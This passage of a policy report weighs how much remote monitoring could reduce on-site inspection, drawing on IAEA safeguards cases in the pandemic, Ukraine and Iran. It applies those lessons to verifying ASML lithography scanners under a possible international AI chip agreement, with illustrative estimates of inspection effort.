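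By June 2025 the IAEA had authorised this technique at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency's newest review program already includes it, and the European Commission is supporting a tool that will add another method of detecting objects. The agency describes the reduction in inspectors' review time as substantial but does not say how many hours are saved.

In the invented reactor example, software that cut review time by 80% would reduce it from 13 working days a year to 2.6. The data link would then save about six staff days instead of adding four. A technician's three-day repair trip would cancel half of that saving.

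The reduction is useful only if the software rarely misses anything. A reviewer loses a few seconds to a false alarm, but if the software misses a container, the movement the camera is there to detect could go unnoticed. The agency could check for misses by having people review a random sample of the pictures the software passed over, which would use up some of the time saved.

Pictures are only part of the data. The IAEA and the European Commission have developed a program called the Integrated Review and Analysis Package. The agency authorised it at more than 20 additional facilities in the year to June 2025. The two bodies are also building an automated extension for Finland's spent fuel repository and the plant that will seal fuel into containers for it. A similar system is in development for two facilities in Japan.

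Governments are encouraging this work. In *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, thanks the agency for reporting on its use of AI and supports using it to make safeguards more efficient. The IAEA's list of funding priorities, *Enhancing capabilities for nuclear verification*, includes wider remote monitoring and machine-learning tools.

Automated review could shorten inspections at facilities without a data link, where inspectors may go through the recordings on site. Where the recordings already go to Vienna or a regional office, the software saves time in the office but not person-days of inspection.

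## What happened when inspectors or data links were cut off

The IAEA's yearly totals mix too many causes to show which visits a data link can replace. Three emergencies since 2020 are a more direct test, because each removed part of the system while the rest kept working. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the data links ran but inspectors struggled to travel. In Ukraine, the war cut the links at two sites. Iran withheld camera recordings, then removed cameras, and has kept inspectors out of its bombed plants since June 2025.

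### Inspecting during the pandemic

From March to November 2020, when many borders were closed and airlines had cancelled many flights, the IAEA still carried out 1,680 inspections and 526 design information verifications (IAEA, 2021). It also made 131 complementary accesses, which are visits under the additional protocol, often to look for undeclared activity. It inspected roughly as many facilities as in 2019.

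The three types of visit in the IAEA's second progress report (2021), which covers the year to June 2021, add up to 3,158. That is almost the same as the 3,155 verification activities the agency reported for 2024, when travel was back to normal. Some of the visits in the earlier period were probably postponed from the spring of 2020, but the total gives no sign that data links had replaced many trips.

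Those trips had become much longer because some countries made inspectors isolate on arrival, at first for 14 days and later for up to 21. Inspectors spent 2,471 days in quarantine in the year to June 2021, about 1.1 days for every inspection. In calendar year 2021 they spent 2,136 days in quarantine, more than 14% of all days in the field. None of this time counts as person-days of inspection.

Quarantine also made it harder to visit several countries in one trip. For the first time, the agency chartered aircraft, using €4.15 million from donors to carry 221 inspectors and technicians to 12 states. If the flights used all the money, they cost about €18,800 per traveller.

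The agency would hardly have paid so much for visits that its existing data links could replace. But the pandemic doesn't show how many visits a much larger network would have replaced. The agency had already dropped some visits because of remote monitoring, so the pandemic tested only those still scheduled in 2020. Most places the agency inspected also had no link. It was receiving more than 1,600 data streams from 31 states and Taiwan. At the later average of 11 to 12 streams per facility, these would have come from about 140 facilities, roughly a tenth of all the places under safeguards.

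### What the agency postponed

The IAEA (2020) reports that it gave priority to inspections with strict time limits and rescheduled equipment installation, maintenance and any verification that could wait without affecting its conclusions.

Short-notice and unannounced inspections were disrupted most. An inspector who has to isolate for two weeks after landing cannot arrive without warning, and no visit is possible at a facility that suspends access. The IAEA had to design substitute measures for each affected state. An IAEA presentation (2021) mentions suspended access among the restrictions that created extra work in the field.

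At South Korea's light-water reactors, unannounced visits replaced permanent remote monitoring. These visits require less equipment, but a closed border can stop them. Inspectors who live in the country are one safeguard. The agency's offices in Tokyo and Toronto helped carry out 264 inspections in the year to June 2021, about 12% of the total, and their staff avoided many of the problems of crossing borders.

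While inspectors' travel was delayed, the agency relied more heavily on data links to maintain continuity of knowledge. Without a link, nobody would have seen a camera's pictures until the next visit, perhaps long after the timeliness goal had passed.

Technicians still had to travel. In the year to June 2021, 49 of them made 183 trips to maintain, upgrade and install equipment, and spent about 2,000 days in the field. That is far more than the 277 person-days of inspection that the agency credited to remote monitoring in 2010, but the figures are not directly comparable. The technicians also worked on equipment without a data link, and their total probably includes travel and quarantine.

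The agency postponed many maintenance jobs in 2020, yet both progress reports cite more than 1,600 data streams. The network could evidently run for some months with less maintenance than planned, although short gaps or poor pictures would not show up in the number of streams.

The IAEA reported that it drew conclusions for 2020 for 183 of the 184 states with safeguards agreements. The exception was North Korea, where it had no inspectors. This is weaker evidence than the visit counts, because the agency was judging whether its own reduced checks had been good enough.

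### Lost links in Ukraine

Russian troops occupied the Chornobyl site on 24 February 2022 and the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant on 4 March. On 8 March the IAEA announced that it had lost remote data transmission from Chornobyl, and a day later it reported the same for Zaporizhzhya. It was still receiving data from Ukraine's three other nuclear power plants. The Zaporizhzhya link failed again for about two weeks from the end of May.

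A camera that loses its data link keeps taking pictures if it still has power and storage space, and the agency can retrieve them once the link works again or an inspector reaches the site. Continuity of knowledge is lost if the camera stops, if it records over old pictures before anyone has copied them, or if the agency cannot rule out tampering. During an outage, headquarters cannot tell whether continuity has been lost, or why.

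IAEA staff had to visit Chornobyl in person. They went in late April 2022, after the Russian troops had left, and worked on the monitoring systems. Inspectors later checked the declared nuclear material. At Zaporizhzhya, Director General Rafael Grossi kept pressing for access after the data link was restored, because inspectors have to verify the fuel in person at set intervals. The first team arrived on 1 September 2022.

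There appears to be no published count of the person-days this work took at either site. The Ukrainian case therefore shows what kind of visit a failed link can lead to, but not how much inspection effort it takes. The Ukrainian government wanted the monitoring to continue, so the obstacles were the fighting and the occupation.

### Iran since 2021

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required. The IAEA could watch the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran ended this extra monitoring in February 2021, after the United States left the deal. Iran's letter, quoted in a report by the IAEA (2021), listed the additional protocol and the "use of modern technologies" among the measures it would stop.

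The IAEA has lost access in stages since then.

| Period | Monitoring and inspections | What the IAEA could no longer establish |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 to June 2022 | Cameras recorded in the centrifuge workshops, but Iran kept the recordings | How many centrifuges Iran was making |
| June 2022 to June 2025 | Iran had removed the extra cameras, but inspectors still verified its declared uranium | How many centrifuges Iran had made |
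| June 2025 to February 2026 | Inspectors could visit undamaged facilities but not the bombed ones | How much enriched uranium Iran had, and where |
| Since 28 February 2026 | Inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant | The status of nuclear material everywhere else |

In the first period the agency had cameras but no access to their data. Iran said it would hand over the recordings only if the United States lifted its sanctions. In June 2021 an attack on a workshop at Karaj destroyed one of the agency's cameras, and Iran could not produce that camera's recording. By September the agency's Director General described its monitoring as "seriously undermined" (IAEA, 2021). In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras but left those that its basic safeguards agreement required.

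Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Some inspections resumed that August. The IAEA's February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), records that inspectors had by then visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once. The remaining one was a power plant in the early stages of construction, with no nuclear material. Inspectors had not entered any of the bombed facilities.

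New attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again. Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), but the agency had no access to the other facilities and no information about their condition.

*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the latest IAEA report, dated 13 November 2026. Inspectors visited Bushehr again on 12–15 September, but Iran refuses to discuss resuming inspections elsewhere while the United States threatens further attacks. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

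The most urgent concern is Iran's highly enriched uranium. The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The agency aims to detect diversion of such material within one month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check this stock for 17 months.

Iran's case shows that remote monitoring is little protection against a state that withdraws its consent, because such a state can cut the data link as well as turn inspectors away. In the pandemic, by contrast, the links kept working largely because governments still wanted the agency to receive the data. Iran's case is poor evidence on what monitoring technology can do. A better camera would not have helped in 2022, because Iran could remove it, and no instrument could have made Iran open the bombed sites.

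### Why switching the cameras back on is not enough

If the camera pointed at a sealed container was off for a week and the seal is broken, someone may have swapped the contents, even if the container looks the same. Restarting the camera starts a new record but does not show what happened during the missing week.

The agency then has to establish a new baseline. Iran would first report what remains at the bombed facilities and where it is. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says that the agency would have to re-establish the inventories from Iran's reports and inspectors' verification. New seals and cameras would have a reliable starting point only after inspectors had measured the material, compared it with the last verified stock and investigated any difference.

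Suppose a store holds 200 identical containers, and a state would have to empty ten of them to get enough material for a weapon. After a gap in monitoring, inspectors would have to measure about 41 randomly chosen containers for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones. At half an hour per container, that takes more than 20 hours. If emptying a single container were enough, they would have to measure 180 for the same chance, which takes 90 hours.

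New measurements can reveal that material is missing without showing where it went. If inspectors found 20 kg less uranium in Iran than they expected, the missing material could be under rubble, or someone could have moved it to a secret site. Measuring the remaining uranium again would not show which.

The gap is harder to repair when the agency was monitoring production. Inspectors can count the centrifuges that Iran shows them, which gives only a minimum. If a workshop can make up to 200 machines a month and nobody monitors it for 20 months, it could have made anywhere from none to 4,000. Production records and purchases of special steel or carbon fibre might narrow the range, but only if the records are complete. By 2025 the IAEA had concluded that it could not restore its continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuge production.

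A gap in monitoring therefore does less lasting damage where inspectors can later find and measure everything that was there before the gap. This would also matter for scanners, because an inspector could find a scanner again more easily than the chips made with it during the gap.

### Tasks that still need someone on site

These cases and the agency's normal procedures suggest seven tasks that need someone on site. Data can reduce the work in most of them, but by very different amounts.

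| Task | Can data make it rarer? | Can data make it shorter? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the inventory | Only if the inspection rules allow longer intervals | Yes, when seals and recordings are intact |
| Checking the design | Rarely | Somewhat, if inspectors prepare from drawings |
| Taking samples | Sometimes, where instruments can measure the material | Slightly |
| Applying and checking seals | Yes for checks, no for attaching them | Yes, with electronic seals |
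| Servicing instruments | Yes per instrument, but more instruments need more servicing | Yes, if technicians know the fault in advance |
| Resolving anomalies | Some, but data also reveal new ones | Yes |
| Looking for undeclared activity | No, and it may become more frequent | Yes, if data narrow the search |

Data links can replace some interim inspections but not the regular inventory check. A sealed reactor core shortens that check, but at a plant that processes powder or liquid, much of the material moves or changes form every day, so seals can cover less of it.

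Inspectors can do part of a design check in an office. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the design of Iran's newest enrichment plant at the headquarters of the country's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. Inspectors would still have had to visit the plant afterwards to compare it with the drawings. Satellite images can show a new building or a covered entrance, but not the pipes or equipment inside.

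Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, which a laboratory tests for traces of uranium or plutonium. They also take small amounts of nuclear material for chemical analysis, though instruments that measure material as it moves may reduce how often they need to. An automatic station like the one in Helsinki can collect air, but only where it is installed. Inspectors choose other places partly because the operator does not expect them to look there.

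An electronic seal with a data link can send an alert within minutes of being opened, so inspectors do not have to return just to check it. Someone must still visit to attach it to the right container after confirming what is inside, although better scheduling can reduce the number of visits, as with Canada's laydown areas.

**Instruments.** The instruments send warnings over the data links, so technicians can plan one trip for several repairs. During the pandemic, this allowed the agency to postpone routine maintenance and concentrate on urgent faults. But a larger network has more parts that can fail, so total repair trips can rise even if each device needs fewer.

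**Anomalies.** Extra data can explain a false alarm without a visit. If a radiation detector registers a sudden increase, for example, a camera may show workers moving a declared container past it. Extra data can also create a need for a visit, as it did in Iran. Satellite images from before February 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing and asked to inspect the tunnels as soon as possible, but Iran has not let inspectors in.

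**Undeclared activity.** Inspectors can use satellite images, trade records and tips to decide where to look, which may prevent a wasted trip or justify a new one. Complementary accesses increased in 2020 even though travel was difficult. Cameras and seals are little help in finding undeclared activity because the agency installs them only at places it already knows about.

Iran declared its new enrichment plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never been inside. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, but only an inspection could confirm that.

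## What lithography scanners record and transmit

At a nuclear plant, the IAEA usually has to install its own cameras and detectors. A scanner already records much of its operation, and ASML has collected data remotely from its customers' machines since 2005. An inspectorate that could use those records might need few instruments of its own, depending on what the records contain and whether inspectors could trust them.

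### What a scanner logs

One of the few public descriptions of a scanner's log comes from a paper by two computer scientists at Leiden University, *Feature Selection for Fault Detection and Prediction based on Event Log Analysis* (Li and van Leeuwen, 2022). The paper uses data from 12 lithography machines but does not name their maker. Each machine's information system adds a line to the log whenever something happens in the machine. The paper's sample log, which has invented values, has five fields: the machine, an event type code, the severity, a description, and the date and time. A scanner can have thousands of event types and produce millions of entries in a fairly short time.

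Li and van Leeuwen wanted to predict faults in the robots that load and unload wafers. They counted how often each type of event occurred per day, kept the 40 most relevant types and looked for days with unusual counts. This identified the fault on or shortly before its known date on 11 of the 12 machines. When they kept all the event types, between 215 and 437 per machine, the method worked on only five. ASML's engineers use AI with machine diagnostics to plan maintenance, according to the company's *Financial performance*.

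An inspector would care more about the part changes. The researchers knew when engineers had replaced parts of each robot, and in their example one type of event appears several times before the replacement date and not after it. The log can therefore reveal a repair indirectly. The replacement dates may come from separate service records, since the sample log has no field for parts.

ASML also knows how many wafers individual EUV machines expose. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) plots the daily output of the most productive machine for each week since 2018, and reports that 51 machines exposed more than 500,000 wafers each in 2022, up from 15 in 2021. ASML needed a count for each machine to compile those figures, though the counts may have come from customers rather than directly from the machines.

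A wafer count does not give the number of chips, or even of finished wafers. ASML's *Strategic report* says that by the end of 2025 customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High NA machines, the newest EUV type. In 2026 ASML announced that Intel alone had passed one million, including wafers for machine tests and research. Use may have grown that quickly, or the two figures may count different things. If a wafer is counted again each time it returns for another layer, one million exposures could mean 500,000 finished wafers with two High NA layers each, or 200,000 with five. To work out the number of finished wafers, an inspector would need to know how many layers the machine printed on each wafer, or which masks it used.

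Detailed settings must exist inside the fab at some point, because ASML sells software that calculates corrections for each exposure. But there appears to be no public list of the fields that a scanner saves, and no public account of how long it keeps them or who can delete them. An inspection plan that relies on a log of masks or exposures would therefore have to assume that the scanner saves one and that it is still there when inspectors need it.

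### What leaves the fab

ASML's remote link runs on secureWISE, a private network that equipment makers use to reach machines in their customers' fabs. *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* (Gerhardt, 2025), written by an ASML engineer, lists what the company does with it. Staff download files on request or on a schedule, and software monitors the machines' performance around the clock. Staff can also send authorised commands to a machine, view its screen and, if the operator approves, take control of the screen.

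The secureWISE network can carry logs and software updates, according to *Secure Remote Connectivity in Semiconductor* (Abegglen, 2025), a presentation for the network's owner, PDF Solutions. The network can also record and replay remote sessions, which could help an inspectorate find out who had changed a machine's software.

The fab decides how much of this the maker can do. According to everything RF's *Telit IoT Solutions Allow Remote Access to Equipment*, a secureWISE server gives the fab full control over how and when a maker connects, and to which machines. PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment* adds that fabs can control access to their process data and production recipes, the instructions for making a particular chip. A recipe would reveal more about what a scanner is making than a wafer count would, but fabs have strong commercial reasons to keep it secret.

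Some fabs have refused remote access altogether. Abegglen calls this a dogma that has survived for more than 20 years and warns that fabs without a proper link turn to riskier channels, such as USB drives and email attachments. PDF Solutions sells remote access, so it has an interest in this argument, but resistance seems to be weakening. The secureWISE network reached over 190 fabs when PDF Solutions announced the purchase, and over 300 manufacturing sites by December 2025. The later figure includes packaging and test plants, which may account for some of the increase. Intel is adopting the network worldwide.

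An inspectorate would need only a tiny part of the data. ASML's machines and their measuring systems produce several terabytes a day, according to ASML's *Data science jobs*. If the record of one wafer were 100 bytes, the records from a scanner that exposed 3,000 wafers a day would total 300,000 bytes a day. The modem in the Finnish air-sampling test could have sent a day's records in little more than a minute.

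It is less clear whether ASML can also switch a machine off remotely. Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* cites unnamed people who said ASML can force an EUV machine to shut down. TNW (2024) reports that the shutdown might work through the software updates that machines need during maintenance, and that ASML declined to comment. Gerhardt's "authorized commands" might include a shutdown, but the slides do not list the commands.

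A remote off switch would do little to reduce inspections. It might stop production after a violation, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the machine had stopped. The switch might also fail if the fab had already disconnected the machine.

### EUV machines and older scanners

ASML monitors its EUV machines most closely. They are few, they need constant servicing, and each is about the size of a school bus and weighs about 180 tonnes (Gore-Langton, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, 2026). According to an ASML document described in TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), 314 EUV machines are in use and 26 have been decommissioned. ASML also says in the document that it can automatically detect any "loss of connectivity" across the fleet and that customers cannot move a machine without its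 help.

Remote monitoring would not cover the 26 decommissioned machines, because a machine without power sends no data. An inspectorate would have to check them in some other way, probably by visiting them.

Deep-ultraviolet scanners are more numerous and varied than EUV scanners. ASML's *Customer support* refers to thousands of ASML systems in customers' fabs, most of which cannot be EUV machines. The PAS 5500 line dates from the early 1990s, more than a decade before ASML adopted secureWISE, and nearly all of those scanners are still in use. ASML intends to keep them running until at least 2035. Gerhardt writes that the link supports all ASML equipment, but some fabs may not have connected their old machines. Some refurbished scanners have new owners, who may not have a service contract with ASML.

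The records of a second-hand machine can be poor. HGP Auction's *ASML 1250B Lens Data Performance Summary* gives test results from 2005 to 2012 for an older deep-ultraviolet scanner. It lists "no recent data" for wafers per hour and includes a note that another result may be inaccurate. ASML may have better records of newer deep-ultraviolet machines. It has published wafer counts for individual EUV machines but does not appear to have done so for deep-ultraviolet ones.

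ASML's remote access to scanners matters most in China, where chipmakers rely on deep-ultraviolet immersion machines. Schilling's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* discusses how banning ASML from servicing machines in China could help the country. A ban would probably also end ASML's remote access to those scanners, so an inspectorate would lose a source of data in a country where it had few others.

### Four questions for an inspector

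An inspector would want to know whether a scanner is where the fab declared it to be, whether it is running, how much it has produced and whether anyone has altered it. For each question, the table lists the existing records and the instruments an inspectorate could add.

| Question | Possible record | What is publicly documented | Added instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it at its declared place? | Machine name and connection to the maker | ASML says it detects lost connections to EUV machines; coverage of older machines is unclear | Tag and seal on the frame, or a camera |
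| Is it running? | Event log and performance data | Both exist, and ASML monitors performance remotely | Power meter, or sensor on the vacuum pumps |
| How much has it produced? | Wafer count | ASML has counts for individual EUV machines | Counter where wafers enter |
| Has anyone altered it? | Faults, part changes and software versions | Dates of part changes exist; a log of software versions is an assumption | Seals on panels, or a camera during servicing |

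The added instruments are suggestions based on nuclear practice, and no trial of any of them on a scanner appears to have been published. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) covers the kinds of seals, cameras and data security that an inspectorate could adapt.

A seal is a suitable way to verify the location of a 180-tonne machine that seldom moves. The data link to the maker is weaker evidence of location because the data pass through the fab's own server. The data show that a machine with a certain name is transmitting, but they do not prove where it is.

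**Operation.** EUV scanners depend on separate equipment that maintains their vacuum and treats their exhaust gases. Tallo, a product manager at the pump maker Edwards, calls this equipment "mission-critical". Pump data would be a useful check on the scanner's log because another company makes the pumps. But pumps may keep running while the scanner is idle, so the data would show only that the scanner could have been working.

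A power meter has a similar limitation, because inspectors could not convert its readings into wafer counts without knowing the scanner's model. ASML reports that the energy an EUV machine uses per wafer pass has fallen by 57% since 2018. The same meter reading could therefore mean about 2.3 times as many passes on a new machine as on one from 2018.

A scanner that ran all year could have exposed widely different numbers of wafers. A machine that exposes 500,000 wafers a year averages about 1,370 a day, but the best machine in Maas and colleagues' data exceeded 3,000 in one day. A counter where wafers enter the scanner would measure the number directly, much as the detectors at Wolsong register each fuel bundle. It would record nothing about the pattern on the wafer, so it would not expose the fab's designs, but it also could not distinguish AI chips from phone chips.

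Most changes to a scanner are legitimate. ASML sells upgrades that make machines in the field faster, so an upgraded scanner might produce much more than the original model could. A broken seal would show that someone had opened a panel, but service engineers routinely open panels. Inspectors would have to match each opening to a service record, and might need to see the machine if they found no match.

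### From service data to inspection data

A dispute in 2026 showed that a government may not accept the maker's records as proof. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that Washington believed one of the company's EUV machines could be operating in China. ASML denied this and circulated the document with the count of 314 machines in use. Senior US officials were unconvinced and alleged that ASML had sent specialised transport equipment and other components to China. ASML denied shipping any EUV-specific equipment there, and the officials published no evidence.

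ASML may well be right, but it was answering an accusation against itself, largely with data that only it could check. Checking a list of connected machines also cannot uncover a machine that isn't on it.

Outsiders can test ASML's figures only roughly. *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023) estimates the average number of wafers per machine per day from ASML's published totals, filling in missing quarters with a curve fitted to five data points. Such an average might expose an implausible total but could not reveal false figures for a single scanner.

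An inspectorate would need to establish that the data were authentic, complete and from the right machine. Gerhardt lists encryption, integrity and authenticity among ASML's requirements for its link, but these protect the data from outsiders on the way from the fab to ASML. An inspectorate also has to consider that the fab, which houses the machine, or ASML, which writes the software, could change the data before they enter the link or after they leave it.

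The fab's own data connections would not solve this problem. PDF Solutions' *Addressing Semiconductor Cybersecurity Challenges Through Industry Standards and Secure Frameworks* argues that the industry did not design its standard equipment interfaces with security in mind. *From Static Compliance to Operational Proof*, from the industry association SEMI, asks whether equipment can continuously demonstrate that it is operating securely. Such proof would help a fab defend itself against hackers, but an inspectorate would need proof that the fab itself could not fake.

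Scanner data can have problematic gaps even if everyone is honest. ASML describes its datasets as "almost always incomplete", and the position sensors in Li and van Leeuwen's data took several readings on some days and none on most others. A maintenance engineer can often work around such gaps, but an inspector has to ask what the machine did during them. A scanner that can expose 3,000 wafers a day could expose up to 15,000 during a five-day gap.

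The machine name in a log is only a label in a file, so to be sure which scanner produced the data, inspectors would probably have to visit the scanner at least once and attach a sealed device with its own secret key.

### How nuclear inspectors share an operator's instruments

The IAEA faces a similar problem when it uses instruments that belong to a plant's operator. Sharing them can save money because modern plants already contain expensive measuring equipment. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) sets out the conditions for sharing. The head of the safeguards department must approve each arrangement, and someone must analyse the system's vulnerabilities as the plant will use it. The instrument stays under seal, so the operator cannot open it without an inspector, even to repair it. The IAEA must also approve and install every software update.

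The IAEA is this strict because it has to treat its partner as a potential adversary with the resources of a state. Tolk and Zendel write that partners are often frustrated by the limits and ask, "Why don't you trust us?" They answer that such trust would often let the partner alter the equipment or data, and the IAEA's conclusions would no longer be independent.

As in the Finnish internet test, a code added to each block of data reveals any alteration. For a shared instrument, a device near the sensor has to add the code, using a secret key, before the operator can alter the data. Sequence numbers and timestamps on the blocks can reveal whether any are missing.

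*An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes a device from Sandia that applies this method to an operator's instrument. The device sits in the instrument's signal path, as close to the sensor as possible, and sends inspectors a secure, exact copy of the data without interfering with the plant. It has been field-tested at Springfields, a nuclear fuel site in Britain.

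A similar device on a scanner could copy a single signal, such as the one from the sensor that detects each wafer entering, while the fab and ASML kept control of the rest of the machine. The device could protect the signal only after copying it, so if the signal was already false, the device would authenticate the false data and send it to the inspectorate.

Sharing more of the scanner under the IAEA's rules would be much harder, because ASML's engineers need to open the machine and update its software, and each of those jobs could require an inspector. ASML says a stopped machine can cost thousands of euros a minute. At an illustrative €2,000 a minute, an eight-hour wait for an inspector would cost €960,000. Tolk and Merkle, in *The impact of safeguards authentication measures on the facility operator*, warn that giving inspectors the access they need can disrupt operations at nuclear plants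 too.

Tolk and Zendel report that adding authentication to a finished design has proved expensive and may be impossible. ASML could design it into new scanners, but hundreds of EUV machines and thousands of older systems are already in use and would have to be retrofitted.

Scanner data are also more sensitive than the data in Finch and colleagues' main example, a plant that seals spent fuel into canisters for disposal. The operator's cranes record the weight and movement of each load, which they consider unlikely to be sensitive. A fab's output and recipes could be valuable to a competitor, which is another reason to copy only a simple count.

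The IAEA avoids showing operators its measurements until they have made their declarations, because an operator who knew the result could adjust the declaration to match. A fab can read its scanner's log before it declares, so a match between the log and the declaration would prove little. With a separate counter, the fab could file its weekly total as a mailbox declaration before the inspectorate disclosed what the counter had recorded.

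The IAEA may still use data from untrusted equipment to check whether other information is consistent, and an inspectorate could use scanner logs in the same way. Suppose a fab declares 14,000 wafers for a week and the scanner's log matches, but a sealed counter has registered 17,500. Inspectors would have to visit to find out why the counts differ. If the counter instead failed for a day, and the scanner's log, pump data and power meter all indicated that the scanner was down for repairs, the inspectorate might accept that it was down and send a technician to fix the counter on the next planned trip.

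## Estimating the savings for scanners and the visits that remain

Inspectors could use seals, counters and scanner logs to check many things without a trip. The number of trips saved would depend on how often they would otherwise come, and no agreement has set a schedule for inspecting scanners. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the person-days needed to inspect scanners or fabs. The savings below are therefore illustrative, calculated from assumed numbers of visits, team sizes and failure rates.

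### Effort in the published proposals

The nearest published figures are in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, where Mauricio Baker compares the effort of inspecting AI hardware with that of nuclear safeguards. He counts inspections rather than person-days. The IAEA made about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while there were between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, and each of the main chipmakers reported fewer than 20 modern fabs. Baker concludes that inspecting AI hardware would take less effort than nuclear safeguards or a roughly similar amount, by which he means less than ten times as much.

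The appendix cannot show what instruments would save, because Baker assumes that fabs have them. His cost estimate depends on checking a fab's output without stopping production, for example by monitoring what enters and leaves its machines. He warns that costs could be much higher otherwise.

Baker also relies on random sampling, which suits chips better than scanners. If a violation requires 10,000 chips, inspectors need to examine only about 0.023% of all AI chips for a 90% chance of finding one of those 10,000. Scanners are far fewer, and each matters more. If ten out of 1,000 declared scanners were missing, inspectors would have to look for about 205 to have the same chance of noticing, or 900 if only one were missing. An inventory visit would therefore have to cover nearly every scanner on the site.

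Other proposals describe the work without estimating how long it would take. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes inspections to verify that a fab stays below a production limit or makes only authorised chip designs. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviews 24 of the IAEA's tools and considers an itemised hardware list for data centres, modelled on the list a nuclear operator prepares for an inventory check. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand the list. Scanner inspections would also need such a body.

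Its design is also unsettled. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, proposes an AI treaty organisation but leaves its staffing, the triggers for automatic inspections and the rules on access for later work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for more research and testing to find arrangements that both countries could accept. Until these questions are settled, any estimate of inspection effort depends on guessing the rules.

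### Which nuclear record fits best

Wolsong is a poor model for scanners, even though it provides the clearest nuclear saving, because instruments there replaced people who were already standing beside the fuel. A scanner is a large, countable machine that seldom moves, and inspectors would visit only occasionally to confirm that it was still there and unaltered. A reactor between refuellings or a store of spent fuel is a closer match.

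The results at such places are mixed. Shin found that person-days of inspection rose slightly at South Korea's light-water reactors after the IAEA removed remote monitoring and introduced unannounced inspections. At Oarai in Japan, which has an experimental reactor, the operator's staff forecast a fall of about a third. Kikuchi and colleagues report an actual reduction of 30% at Tokai, but Tokai processes plutonium and has resident inspectors, so it resembles a chip factory's production line more than a row of stored items.

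There is even less evidence from stores. The German trial at Ahaus, described in *Ahaus Field Test Remote Data Transmission Phase II*, appears to have no published count of inspections saved. A range from a slight rise to a cut of about a third is therefore a rough guide at best. None of these cases isolates the effect of adding a data link.

The right comparison also depends on what an agreement limits. If it limits where scanners may be, inspectors can treat each one like a sealed container. If it limits how many chips a fab makes, Tokai's mix of flow instruments and random inspections becomes more relevant, because the scanner is then part of a production process.

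The two aims need very different inspection intervals. Suppose an AI chip needs 20 EUV exposures per wafer, and each wafer yields 60 good chips. A scanner that makes 500,000 exposures a year could then expose enough wafers for 1.5 million chips a year, or about 4,100 a day. Baker assumed in 2023 that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. On these figures, one scanner could make the EUV exposures for 10,000 chips in less than three days and for 100,000 in less than four weeks.

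The chips would still have to go through the rest of the fab, then through packaging and into a data centre, which gives inspectors more time. Even so, visits every three months could easily miss a short burst of undeclared production, though they would be frequent enough to detect that a 180-tonne scanner was missing.

### One hundred hypothetical sites

A hypothetical inspection regime covers 100 fabs with about ten scanners each. Two inspectors visit each fab five times a year, four times for a one-day interim visit and once for a three-day inventory visit. The interim visits take eight person-days per site and the inventory visit takes six, for a total of 14 per site and 1,400 across all 100. If each inspector spends two days travelling per trip, travel adds 2,000 person-days.

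Suppose seals, counters and data links make three of the four interim visits unnecessary. In a less favourable version, two technicians also have to spend one day a year at each site servicing the instruments.

| | Days on site | Travel days | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remote monitoring | 1,400 | 2,000 | 3,400 |
| Data replace three interim visits | 800 (43% less) | 800 (60% less) | 1,600 (53% less) |
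| The same, plus a yearly service trip | 1,000 (29% less) | 1,200 (40% less) | 2,200 (35% less) |
| Data replace all four interim visits, with no service trip | 600 (57% less) | 400 (80% less) | 1,000 (71% less) |

The service trip cancels a third of the saving in both travel and days on site. If the inspectorate counted only inspectors' days, as the IAEA does, it could correctly report a 43% fall in those days, even though the time its staff spent on site fell by only 29%.

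Even with perfect data, remote monitoring could save at most 57% of the days on site, because the inventory visit remains. To save more, the inspectorate would have to make that visit shorter or less frequent. An inventory every second year, with no interim visits, would reduce the average to 300 person-days a year, but inspectors might go two years without seeing a given scanner.

The example also assumes that data can replace three visits. That would be reasonable if inspectors came only to check seals and read counters. If they also came to confirm which chip designs the fab was making, the visits would have to continue, because a wafer counter could not show this. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes inspections that would check both the kind and the quantity of chips.

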